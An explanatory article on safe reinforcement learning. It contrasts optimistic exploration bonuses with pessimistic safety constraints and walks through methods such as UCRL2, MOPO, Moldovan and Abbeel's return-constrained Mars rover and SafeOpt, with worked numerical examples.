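# Optimistic exploration and pessimistic safety constraints in agents with uncertain models

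## Why the same uncertainty invites exploration and forbids it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It tries an action, observes the result and any reward, and adjusts its behaviour. Because the agent starts out ignorant, it must spend some of its time on exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An agent that explores too little can stay mediocre permanently. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm while it learns, so a robot should be able to learn about stairs without falling down them.

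Optimistic exploration and pessimistic safety constraints conflict over the actions an agent knows least about. The less data the agent has about an action, the more it can learn by trying it, and the less anyone can guarantee about the result.

### Decision problems, costs and models

The usual mathematical model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ specifies which action to take in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The problem is interesting when the agent does not know $p$ beforehand.

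A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a fixed budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty, and the agent would always accept a few collisions for a shortcut with a high enough reward.

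Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system with adjustable parameters that takes the current state and action and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation (such as a camera image) and the reward. The agent can then improve its policy on simulated sequences of events without acting in the real environment.

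A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more data arrives. After two tosses of a fair coin, you don't know whether it is fair or how it will land next. After ten thousand, you can be confident that it is fair, but you still can't predict the next toss. Exploration should target only epistemic uncertainty, because more data doesn't reduce the aleatoric kind. Safety constraints must account for both, because an action that fails at random one time in five is dangerous even if the agent's model of it is accurate.

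The confidence set contains all models still compatible with the data at some chosen level, for instance 95%. If the set contains the truth with that probability, the model is calibrated. For an average over $n$ trials, the set is an interval around the average. Its half-width, the margin, shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times the data.

### Optimism, and what it takes for granted

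An agent that repeatedly fits a model to its data and plans with it can settle on a model that is correct for the actions it takes and wrong about the ones it has stopped taking. Every new observation then agrees with the model, so nothing corrects the mistake. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem back to the control theory of the 1970s.

Optimism is the classic cure. The agent plans as if the most favourable model in its confidence set were true. For a single action with average reward $\hat r(a)$ over $n(a)$ trials, that means ranking it by

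$$\hat r(a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(a)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. An action with a high score is either good, in which case taking it pays, or poorly known, in which case taking it shrinks the margin and the score comes down.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave this old trick the formal justification it had lacked. Until their agent has tried an action in a state some fixed number of times, it assumes that the action gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives the maximum forever. Once the count reaches the threshold, the observed frequencies replace this assumption. This is cruder than the formula above, because the bonus disappears all at once instead of shrinking gradually. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an agent planning with this model either gets close to the best achievable reward or runs into something unfamiliar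 and learns, and that the learning takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. That number can still be very large. The threshold in the proof is at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$, which comes to 64 billion visits for each action in each state with 10 states, a planning horizon of 10, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.

The shrinking margin appears in UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It works in episodes:

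1. From the counts so far, compute the average reward and the observed transition frequencies for every state and action.
2. Form the set of all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within the margins around those estimates.
3. Find the MDP in that set, and the policy for it, with the highest long-run reward.
4. Follow the policy until the agent has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together, then start again.

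Jaksch and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, regret stays below $34\,D S\sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The bound depends on the diameter $D$, which is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for the worst-case pair of states. Exploration may land the agent in a bad part of the MDP, and $D$ limits how long it takes to get out. If some state has no way out, such as a broken robot at the bottom of the stairs, $D$ is infinite and the bound is no guarantee. Brafman and Tennenholtz likewise say that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. So the best-known guarantees for optimism assume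 that permanent damage cannot happen, although most safety concerns are about permanent damage.

Pessimism turns the formula around. The agent plans as if the least favourable model in the confidence set were true, which for costs means adding the margin to the estimate and allowing the action only if

$$\hat c(a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(a)}} \le d.$$

Both formulas use the same data and margin, but a large margin raises an action's rank in the first and disqualifies it in the second.

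### One quantity with two signs

Deep learning has no visit counts to rely on, because an agent that sees camera images practically never sees the same state twice. The common substitute is an ensemble: train several networks on the same prediction task and look at how far apart their answers are. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) made that spread a reward, and Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined it with a world model in an agent called Plan2Explore. Five small networks each predict the features of the next image, with mean predictions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ and overall average $\mu'$, and the agent's reward is their variance:

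$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \big(\mu_k(s,a) - \mu'\big)^2.$$

The agent trains its exploration policy inside the world model, so it can seek out places where it expects the networks to disagree before it has visited them. Disagreement is a better exploration reward than prediction error because a noisy environment keeps prediction error high forever, whereas with enough data the networks converge on the same average outcome and the reward fades. On 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore learned its world model without any task reward. When Sekar and colleagues then gave it a task, it performed nearly as well as Dreamer, a comparable agent that had seen the rewards throughout training. Because the tasks were simulated, the agent could fall over repeatedly without damage.

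In the same month Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put a minus sign in front of uncertainty. Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot gather more. It learns a world model from the recordings and trains a policy in it with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find spots where the model is wrong in its favour. One test used recordings of a simulated two-legged runner and asked for a policy that jumps. MOPO scored about 4,017, more than double the best recorded episode. With the penalty removed the average was −981, with enormous variation between runs.

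The symmetry with Plan2Explore is less neat than textbook accounts suggest. In the original MOPO, each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and the method subtracts the largest of those spreads as a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) classifies MOPO's spread-based penalty as aleatoric uncertainty and points out that MOReL, a method from the same year as MOPO, penalised disagreement. Yu and colleagues also tried disagreement as an alternative in MOPO. It did about as well on two standard datasets and somewhat worse on the two tasks furthest from the data, scoring 3,577 on the jumping task.

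The same measure of uncertainty can therefore serve as a bonus or a penalty, though the two best-known papers used slightly different versions of it. Neither version is an especially good measure of model error. Lu and colleagues compared several penalties with the model's true error on the simulated runner. The rank correlation was around 0.8 on recordings from unfamiliar policies, but only about 0.6 on the paths of policies that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. A second simulated body, a hopper, showed no such drop. They also found that a penalty can be small even far from the data. This is fine if the model generalises well there, but anyone using the penalty for safety would need to know that it does.

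The mathematical link between the signs is tighter than the history. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the learned model, and suppose $u(s,a)$ really does bound the model's error everywhere. Yu and colleagues show that, with a suitable $\lambda$,

$$\hat J(\pi) - \lambda\, U(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi) + \lambda\, U(\pi),$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty that the policy meets along its imagined path. MOPO maximises the left-hand side. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, maximise an expression of the right-hand kind: reward plus $\lambda$ times epistemic uncertainty, summed over a path through the model's average prediction. They prove from a similar lemma that it is an optimistic estimate of the true return, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics are smooth enough for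 a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point). At $\lambda = 0$ the agent simply trusts its model, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it becomes a pure explorer like Plan2Explore.

Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking spot and received reward only near the goal. The car learned to do this in 20 real episodes. Without the bonus, the same learner succeeded in one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the other four.

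Whether uncertainty should count for or against an action depends mostly on whether experience can correct a mistake in time. An agent that overrates an action and can try it will soon learn better. If the agent has only old recordings to learn from, it never finds out, and Yu and colleagues likewise say that the model error that drives exploration online becomes harmful when interaction is impossible. Safety problems combine both cases, since the agent can interact and discover its mistake but may cause damage in doing so.

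Mete and colleagues instead create optimism without estimating uncertainty. They add a term to the world model's training that nudges its imagined transitions towards outcomes with higher reward, while the rest of the training keeps it fitted to real data. The term's weight must be small; they use 0.0001, and 0.1 wrecks performance. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the mean score relative to humans rose from 97% to 153%. That average deserves some suspicion, because Krull and Up N Down alone account for about 54 of the 55 points gained, and on Krull the median run was worse with optimism than without. The gains on tasks with rare rewards, such as swinging up a pole, fit the theory better. The method's drawback for safety, which does not matter for Atari, is that it produces no margin to add to a cost estimate.

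### Two actions, worked through

The conflict can arise in a problem where the agent faces the same decision repeatedly. Suppose the margin is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the cost limit is 0.3. The agent has tried action A 100 times and action B only 4 times, with the trials of B made, say, before the limit applied.

| | Trials | Margin | Mean reward | Optimistic reward | Mean cost | Pessimistic cost |
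|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The same four trials can reasonably support both choosing B and ruling it out. An optimistic agent picks B because it scores B at 1.0 and the alternative at 0.7. B fails a pessimistic safety test because its cost could be as high as 0.6.

A tempting compromise is to put everything into one score, with a bonus of weight $k$ for uncertainty about reward and a penalty of weight $m$ for uncertainty about cost. (The mean costs are equal, so subtracting them changes nothing.) But both terms multiply the same margin, and only their difference survives:

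$$\text{A: } 0.6 + 0.1\,(k-m), \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + 0.5\,(k-m).$$

The agent chooses B whenever $k - m$ exceeds 0.25. The two coefficients affect the choice only through their difference. With $k = m = 1$, the agent behaves exactly as if it ignored uncertainty. With $k = 5$ and $m = 4$, it behaves as if $k = 1$ and $m = 0$, and chooses B. The sum does not include the limit of 0.3.

The agent must therefore estimate reward and cost separately. It maximises optimistic reward, but only among actions whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. In the example, only A meets the limit, so the agent cannot choose B, however high B's optimistic reward is.

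It also leaves the agent stuck. If the average cost stays at 0.1, B passes only when $0.1 + 1/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 0.3, which takes 25 trials, 21 more than it has had. If the average rises to 0.2, B needs 100. But only trials of B shrink its margin, and the rule permits none. The agent can choose A a million times and learn nothing more about B, which may be safe and better than A. This is the same trap as in control theory, except that there the agent failed to try the action through neglect, and here a safety rule forbids it.

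### Ways out, and two kinds of limit

The agent can still explore B by taking it with probability $q$ and taking A otherwise. Its pessimistic expected cost is then $0.2\,(1-q) + 0.6\,q$, which stays within 0.3 as long as $q$ is at most 0.25. At that rate, the missing 21 trials take about 84 rounds on average. In practice they take fewer, because the permitted $q$ grows as B's margin shrinks, reaching about 0.43 after nine trials of B.

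This works only if the limit applies to expected cost, as it does in a CMDP. Expected cost is an average over all possible runs, so an agent meets a budget of 0.3 if half its runs have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 0.6. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the same budget allows a crash in three of every ten runs. Limiting the average may be acceptable when the cost is wear on a gearbox or a delivery robot's late arrivals.

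A limit on every step, by contrast, requires each action to pass the test by itself, so low-cost steps can't offset high-cost ones. The permitted share of B is then zero, because B's cost could be 0.6 whenever the coin selects it. Per-step limits suit irreversible damage, but they are hard to guarantee over a long run. If each step independently stays safe with probability 99.9%, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe throughout only about 37% of the time. Papers on safe exploration use "safe" for both kinds of limit, so it is worth checking which one a guarantee refers to.

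Evidence from similar actions helps under either kind. Suppose the designer knows that the costs of A and B differ by at most 0.05, perhaps because B is the same manoeuvre at a slightly higher speed. A's cost is at most 0.2, so B's is at most 0.25, and B passes without further trials. Methods that expand a set of safe options from a known starting point use this kind of inference. The inference depends on the 0.05 bound, which has to come from somewhere other than trials of B.

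The remaining option is outside help. Someone else can supply the 21 trials, or a mentor who already knows about B can take over when the agent reaches something unfamiliar. A simulator can provide some of this help if it accurately models what might go wrong. A human mentor still faces the risk of those trials, but an experienced operator may handle it better than an agent with four data points.

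## A rover that may explore only where it can return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) presents an early algorithm that plans with both an exploration bonus and a safety constraint. The agent goes where it expects to learn most, as long as it will probably be able to get back. The main example is a Mars rover, which can drive down into a crater but can't climb out if the walls are too steep.

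### Why exploration theory assumes a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The textbook definition, which Baumann, Noorani and colleagues give in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), is stricter. It requires that under every fixed policy, even a bad one, the agent ends up circulating through the same group of states wherever it starts. Papers on regret, such as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), call the looser property "communicating". It amounts to the finite diameter that Jaksch and colleagues need for their bound.

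Brafman and Tennenholtz explain why theorists assume that there is a way back. Suppose that only one action in some state is good, and every other action leads somewhere of very low value from which the agent can't return. An agent without prior knowledge has to try the actions and compare the results to find the good one, but after its first wrong choice it can't go back to try the others. So it can learn good behaviour only for states that it can revisit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) says that nearly all of learning theory still assumes that an agent can recover from any error.

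Average reward is a poor guide where that assumption fails. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot, and the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can continue earning.

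Getting trapped is bad for an explorer even if only information matters. The exploration bonus rewards the rover for visiting a crater floor, like any other unvisited ground, so the rover drives in, cannot get out, and can explore only the crater from then on.

### A minimum probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel represent the agent's uncertainty as a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities $P$. For the rover, this is a distribution over possible terrains. A belief gives each model a weight, whereas a confidence set only includes or excludes it.

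The safety level $\delta$ is the minimum probability of being able to return. Picture the rover leaving its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ an operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{\pi_r}\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

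The outer average is over terrains drawn from the belief, and the inner average is over the rover's position when it is recalled. In CMDP terms, being unable to return has a cost of 1 and the budget is $1-\delta$. Because the constraint limits an average, $\delta = 0.8$ permits a plan that always strands the rover in some terrains, as long as their total probability under the belief is at most a fifth.

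Moldovan and Abbeel chose this rather involved definition because simpler ones fail. Marking each state and action as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because safety depends on how often the agent goes there and what it does next. They construct a small example in which a safe policy and a disastrous one use the same action and pass through the same state. Requiring only that each possible terrain contain some way back also fails. The way back might be up in half of the terrains and left in the other half, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. The definition therefore requires a single return policy.

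The most important failure for planning comes from averaging the terrains into one model. For example, a gate on the way home might be either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening the gate, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, there is a 50% chance that it will never get through.

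### Replacing an intractable constraint with a stricter one

Working with the exact constraint is NP-hard, so a method that handled every case efficiently would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT. In 3SAT, each condition in a list requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the list into a route home with one stage per condition. Each stage has three passages, one per statement, and a passage is open only if its statement is true. The agent's belief gives every assignment equal weight. The agent then has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment meets every condition, so a method for deciding whether a safe policy exists would also solve 3SAT.

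They get around this by constraining a lower bound on the return probability, which they can compute. The agent plans in the averaged model after all, with transition probabilities $p = \mathbb{E}_\beta[P]$, but pays a penalty wherever the belief is unsure what an action does:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min(0,\; P(s'\mid s,a) - p(s'\mid s,a))\big].$$

The penalty is zero for an action whose transition probabilities the agent knows and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, for any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 in every possible terrain, such as a probability of return, the averaged model with this penalty never gives a higher value than the true average over the belief. (The proceedings version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* prints "max" in place of "min", a misprint that would turn the penalty into a bonus.)

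For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability $q$ under the belief, the penalty is $-2q(1-q)$. At the gate, $q = 0.5$ and each attempt costs 0.5. The value $v$ of standing at the gate then satisfies

$$v = -0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5\,v,$$

which gives $v = 0$. The plain averaged model put the probability of return at 1, the truth is 0.5, and the corrected figure is 0. For general $q$ the same equation gives $v = 1 - 2(1-q)$, so the method doubles the probability of failure. That is wasteful, but it errs on the safe side.

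The algorithm has two steps:

1. Find the return policy. In the averaged model, reaching home earns 1 and ends the run, and every uncertain move on the way earns its penalty $\sigma$. The solution gives the best return policy and, for each state $s$, a lower bound $v(s)$ on the probability of getting home from there.
2. Find the exploration policy. With $r$ for the reward and $\xi$ for the exploration bonus, solve

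$$\max_{\pi_o}\; \mathbb{E}^{p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\sum_t \gamma^t (r + \xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^{p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\sum_t \gamma^t\big[(1-\gamma)\,v(S_t) + \gamma\,\sigma\big] \ge \delta.$$

The probability of recall at each time step is $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The first planning step is an ordinary MDP and the second is a CMDP, and linear programming solves both. The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes, and plans again from its new position. Solutions to the second planning step often choose randomly among several actions, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. The agent therefore takes whichever of those actions has the best safety value.

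Uncertainty raises this plan's objective through $\xi$ and lowers the left side of the constraint through $\sigma$. Because the constraint is separate from the objective, a bigger bonus can't make up for failing the safety requirement, as it could in a single combined score. An agent that is forbidden to try an action may never learn about it. In Moldovan and Abbeel's approach, beliefs about different states can be correlated and agents can see neighbouring ground, so the rover can learn about a slope without driving down it.

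### The grid world

In the first experiment, each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent initially believes all five heights are equally likely. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the surrounding squares. The exploration bonus, a modified version of R-max, grows with the number of unknown squares that a move would reveal.

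In one example, the agent could move east, where the bonuses are much higher. The way back leads through an unknown square south of the start, and one of that square's five possible heights would block it, so the probability of return is 0.8. At $\delta = 1$ the agent refuses to move east. It accepts only at $\delta = 0.6$ or below, rather than at 0.8, because the method doubles the 20% risk of failure to 40%.

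The agent's refusal of a move need not be permanent. On another map, it at first rejects a move to the south-east because it knows of no return path. After seeing more of the terrain by exploring elsewhere, it finds that the move is safe. An agent with the same bonus but without the constraint enters a trap on that map with its third action.

Moldovan and Abbeel also compared explorers on randomly generated grids, running 1,000 trials on the smallest size (10 by 10) and 20 on the largest (40 by 40). The constrained agent uncovered a larger fraction of the map than the unconstrained ones. The constraint corrects a mistake in the unconstrained planner's objective, which leaves out what the agent loses by getting trapped. Moldovan and Abbeel call the result somewhat counterintuitive, since a constraint normally makes an objective harder to achieve.

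### Two square kilometres of Mars

The second experiment used real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its initial belief came from satellite measurements with a resolution of one metre, and it could measure nearby heights more precisely as it drove. A Mars rover has to make some decisions alone, because signals from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive and it can drive about 20 metres in that time.

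Each run lasted 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel judged success by the reduction in entropy, a measure of the rover's total uncertainty about the heights.

| Setting | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.98$ | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| $\delta = 0.90$ | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| $\delta = 0.70$ | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. The constrained rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one even at the cautious level of 0.98, and eleven times as much at 0.70. A constraint of 0.98 computed from the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, as the gate example would suggest. The rover could not explore at $\delta = 1$, because a belief with normally distributed heights leaves every slope some chance of being too steep.

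There is too little evidence to conclude that 0.70 is a good setting. Moldovan and Abbeel give one result per level on one map, and they don't report how often a rover at each level would end up stranded. A bolder rover will see more if it happens to avoid the craters.

The algorithm makes the current position the new home at every step, so each plan ensures only a probable return to where that plan began. Setting $\delta = 0.98$ therefore doesn't give the rover a 98% chance of surviving the mission. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the guarantee holds per step and not jointly over the run. They also object to how much computation it takes to solve a large linear program each time. Six seconds of planning is short compared with a 16-minute signal delay, but this grid has only 5,000 squares,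 and a robot that must react quickly couldn't wait that long.

### Harm that leaves a way back

A robot can do a lot of damage and still get home. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel mention a household robot that has to explore its surroundings but should not damage objects or hurt people. If the robot bumps into someone who recovers fully, the return constraint counts no harm at all. The definition also asks only for an eventual return, so a rover that needs a year to get back satisfies it as well as one that needs an hour. (They note that one could add a deadline.)

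How the constraint treats broken objects depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records only the robot's position, smashing a vase doesn't affect the probability of return. If it also records the vase, the robot can never return to the state with the vase intact, so smashing it counts as irreversible, like falling into a crater. But every other permanent change that the state records also counts as irreversible, including harmless ones such as wheel tracks in the dust. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows extra constraints, for example on the probability of leaving a set of states that an expert has declared safe, but someone has to know in advance which states belong in that set.

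### When the belief is wrong

The rover computes its probability of return from its own belief, so a high $\delta$ gives no protection if the belief is wrong. Suppose the rover believes that each of two routes home has a 10% chance of being impassable. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If a single error in the satellite survey would affect both, the chance is 10%, and a plan that looks 99% safe is only 90% safe. The belief in the Mars experiment treats the heights of different squares as independent.

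The belief also covers the rover's own abilities. Turchetta and colleagues, whose algorithm adds a check for return routes to a growing set of safe squares, simulated the same rover at the same site. They assumed it could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, while Moldovan and Abbeel limited it to 5 degrees, the most it could manage without slipping. Both papers cite the same engineering guide. If the lower figure were right, a rover that planned with the higher one would count on return routes it couldn't climb and could get stuck at the bottom of a slope. A similar error occurred in one of Turchetta and colleagues' comparison runs. The rover checked for a way back, but its model of possible moves treated the ground as flat, so it found a return route from everywhere and drove over the edge of the crater.

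Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how much harm a poor estimate of the return probability can do. In one of their simulations, an agent has to pass a trap, a region that pulls it in with more force than it can produce. A shield overrides the agent whenever a learned estimate of the probability of return falls too low. With the trap at a quarter of its maximum size, the shield cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero, but at three quarters it cut the share only from 89% to 88%. The learned estimate was at fault, because a shield that used the simulator's true answer kept the agent out of traps of every size. With the two largest traps, though, that agent never reached its goal either.

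## Growing a set of options known to be safe

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needs a belief about the whole terrain before it sets off. An agent can instead start from one option already known to be safe, take measurements there, and use them to add similar options a few at a time. An option can be a controller setting, a place on a map or a whole policy. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and most later work builds on it.

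The setting is simpler than an MDP. Each trial of an option $x$ gives a noisy measurement of an unknown function $f(x)$, and choosing one option doesn't affect which options are available next. Every option the algorithm tries must satisfy $f(x) \ge h$ for a fixed threshold $h$; meeting the threshold on average isn't enough. The function $f$ measures both reward and safety. For example, a physician adjusting a spinal implant wants the strongest muscle response and wants to avoid any stimulation that produces a very weak one. Because high values are safe here, the pessimistic test uses a lower bound on $f(x)$.

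### From one safe setting to the next

The margins come from a Gaussian process with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two options are correlated. A measurement at one option therefore reduces the uncertainty at similar ones. If the standard deviation is 1 everywhere to begin with, a single noise-free measurement reduces it elsewhere to $\sqrt{1-k^2}$, which is 0.44 where the correlation is 0.9 and 0.87 where it is 0.5. SafeOpt uses the bounds

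$$\ell(x) = \mu(x) - b\,\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = \mu(x) + b\,\sigma(x),$$

where the multiplier $b$ sets the confidence level.

SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast $f$ can change: the values at two options differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d(x,x')$ between them. It plays the part of the 0.05 bound in the example of two similar actions, but for every pair of options. From these ingredients SafeOpt computes three sets in each round:

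- The safe set $S_t$ contains every option $x'$ for which some $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$.
- The maximisers $M_t$ are the safe options that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
- The expanders $G_t$ are the safe options $x$ for which some $x'$ outside the safe set satisfies $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$.

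The algorithm then measures whichever maximiser or expander has the widest interval. The tests for the safe set and for the expanders differ only in the bound they use. SafeOpt uses the pessimistic bound on safety to decide which options it may try, and the optimistic bound to decide which of those are worth measuring because they might enlarge the safe set.

Suppose a device has settings numbered from 1 upwards, the threshold is 1.0, and neighbouring settings differ in value by at most 0.5. SafeOpt has so far certified settings 1 to 4.

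| Setting | Interval for $f$ | Could it be the best? | Could it certify setting 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.1 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2.0 to 2.2 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1.75 to 1.95 | no | no |
| 4 | 1.3 to 1.9 | no | yes |

Setting 5 fails the safety test for now, because the lower bound at setting 4 guarantees it a value of only $1.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$. If setting 4 turned out as good as its upper bound, that guarantee would rise to $1.9 - 0.5 = 1.4$, so setting 4 is an expander. It also has the widest interval of the three candidates, so SafeOpt measures it. Suppose its true value is 1.6 and a few measurements narrow the interval to between 1.5 and 1.7. The guaranteed value for setting 5 is then $1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0$, and setting 5 joins the safe set before it has been tried. Setting 6 can't join until setting 5 has been measured.

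### Why optimism about reward gets stuck

A simpler algorithm would keep the same safe set and always try the setting with the highest upper bound on reward. In the example, it would never measure setting 4. That setting is worth at most 1.9 and setting 2 is worth at least 2.0, so the upper bound of setting 2 stays higher however often the algorithm measures setting 2. (Those measurements also reveal a little about setting 4 through the kernel. Assume that it is too little to raise the lower bound there to 1.5.) If the value climbed steadily after setting 5 and reached 3.2 at setting 8, the algorithm would never measure setting 8, because it would first have to measure setting 4, which is in fact worse than setting 2.

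Measuring setting 4 is useful only because of the settings it would allow the agent to try afterwards. An optimistic estimate of setting 4's own reward does not include that benefit.

Sui and colleagues tested this simpler algorithm, which they called Safe-UCB, on 100 random functions. They started from 100 different safe points on each function and allowed 100 measurements per run. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it passed over low-reward points at the boundary, and SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. The difference was small on two real datasets, one of film ratings and one of muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt covered slightly more films than Safe-UCB, and the options they tried were about equally good. A purely optimistic algorithm without a safe set quickly chose options below the safety threshold on both datasets.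 For example, its fourth recommendation to a fan of *Return of the Jedi* was a film that the user had rated below the threshold.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every option SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of measurements it identifies an option within $\epsilon$ of the best one it could safely reach. This probability covers the whole run, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee restarts at every step. The number of measurements in the theorem grows with the size of the reachable region and at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^2$.

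### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied a modified SafeOpt to a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. In each five-second trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways. Its controller had two gains, numbers that determined how strongly it reacted to position errors and to velocity. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It began with a controller that was stable but flew poorly.

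After 30 flights, the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response without ever flying a combination of gains below the safety threshold. The first three flights used gains very close to the initial ones, to establish a small safe region. Later flights tried gains that were further apart, and the last ones concentrated around the best gains. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to find a maximum without regard to safety, would have started with the combination the model was most uncertain about. That combination made the quadrotor unstable.

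Berkenkamp and colleagues had to set the threshold slightly below the initial controller's performance. At exactly that level, the initial controller would have had no margin, and the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring controller as safe. They also defined safety as good enough performance, reasoning that an unstable aircraft performs badly over a long enough flight. This works for hovering, but a controller can score well and still be dangerous in ways the score doesn't measure.

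Their version dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified a combination as safe whenever its own lower bound passed the threshold, with the multiplier $b$ set to 2. The continuity assumption then depended entirely on the kernel. They set the kernel so that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly change performance, a cautious choice that slows the expansion of the safe set.

### Rovers that have to drive to their measurements

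An operator can enter any gains for the next flight, but a rover can only measure places it can drive to. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm SafeMDP therefore adds two conditions to SafeOpt's Lipschitz test. The rover must be able to reach a new state in one move from the current safe set, and it must be able to get back through certified states.

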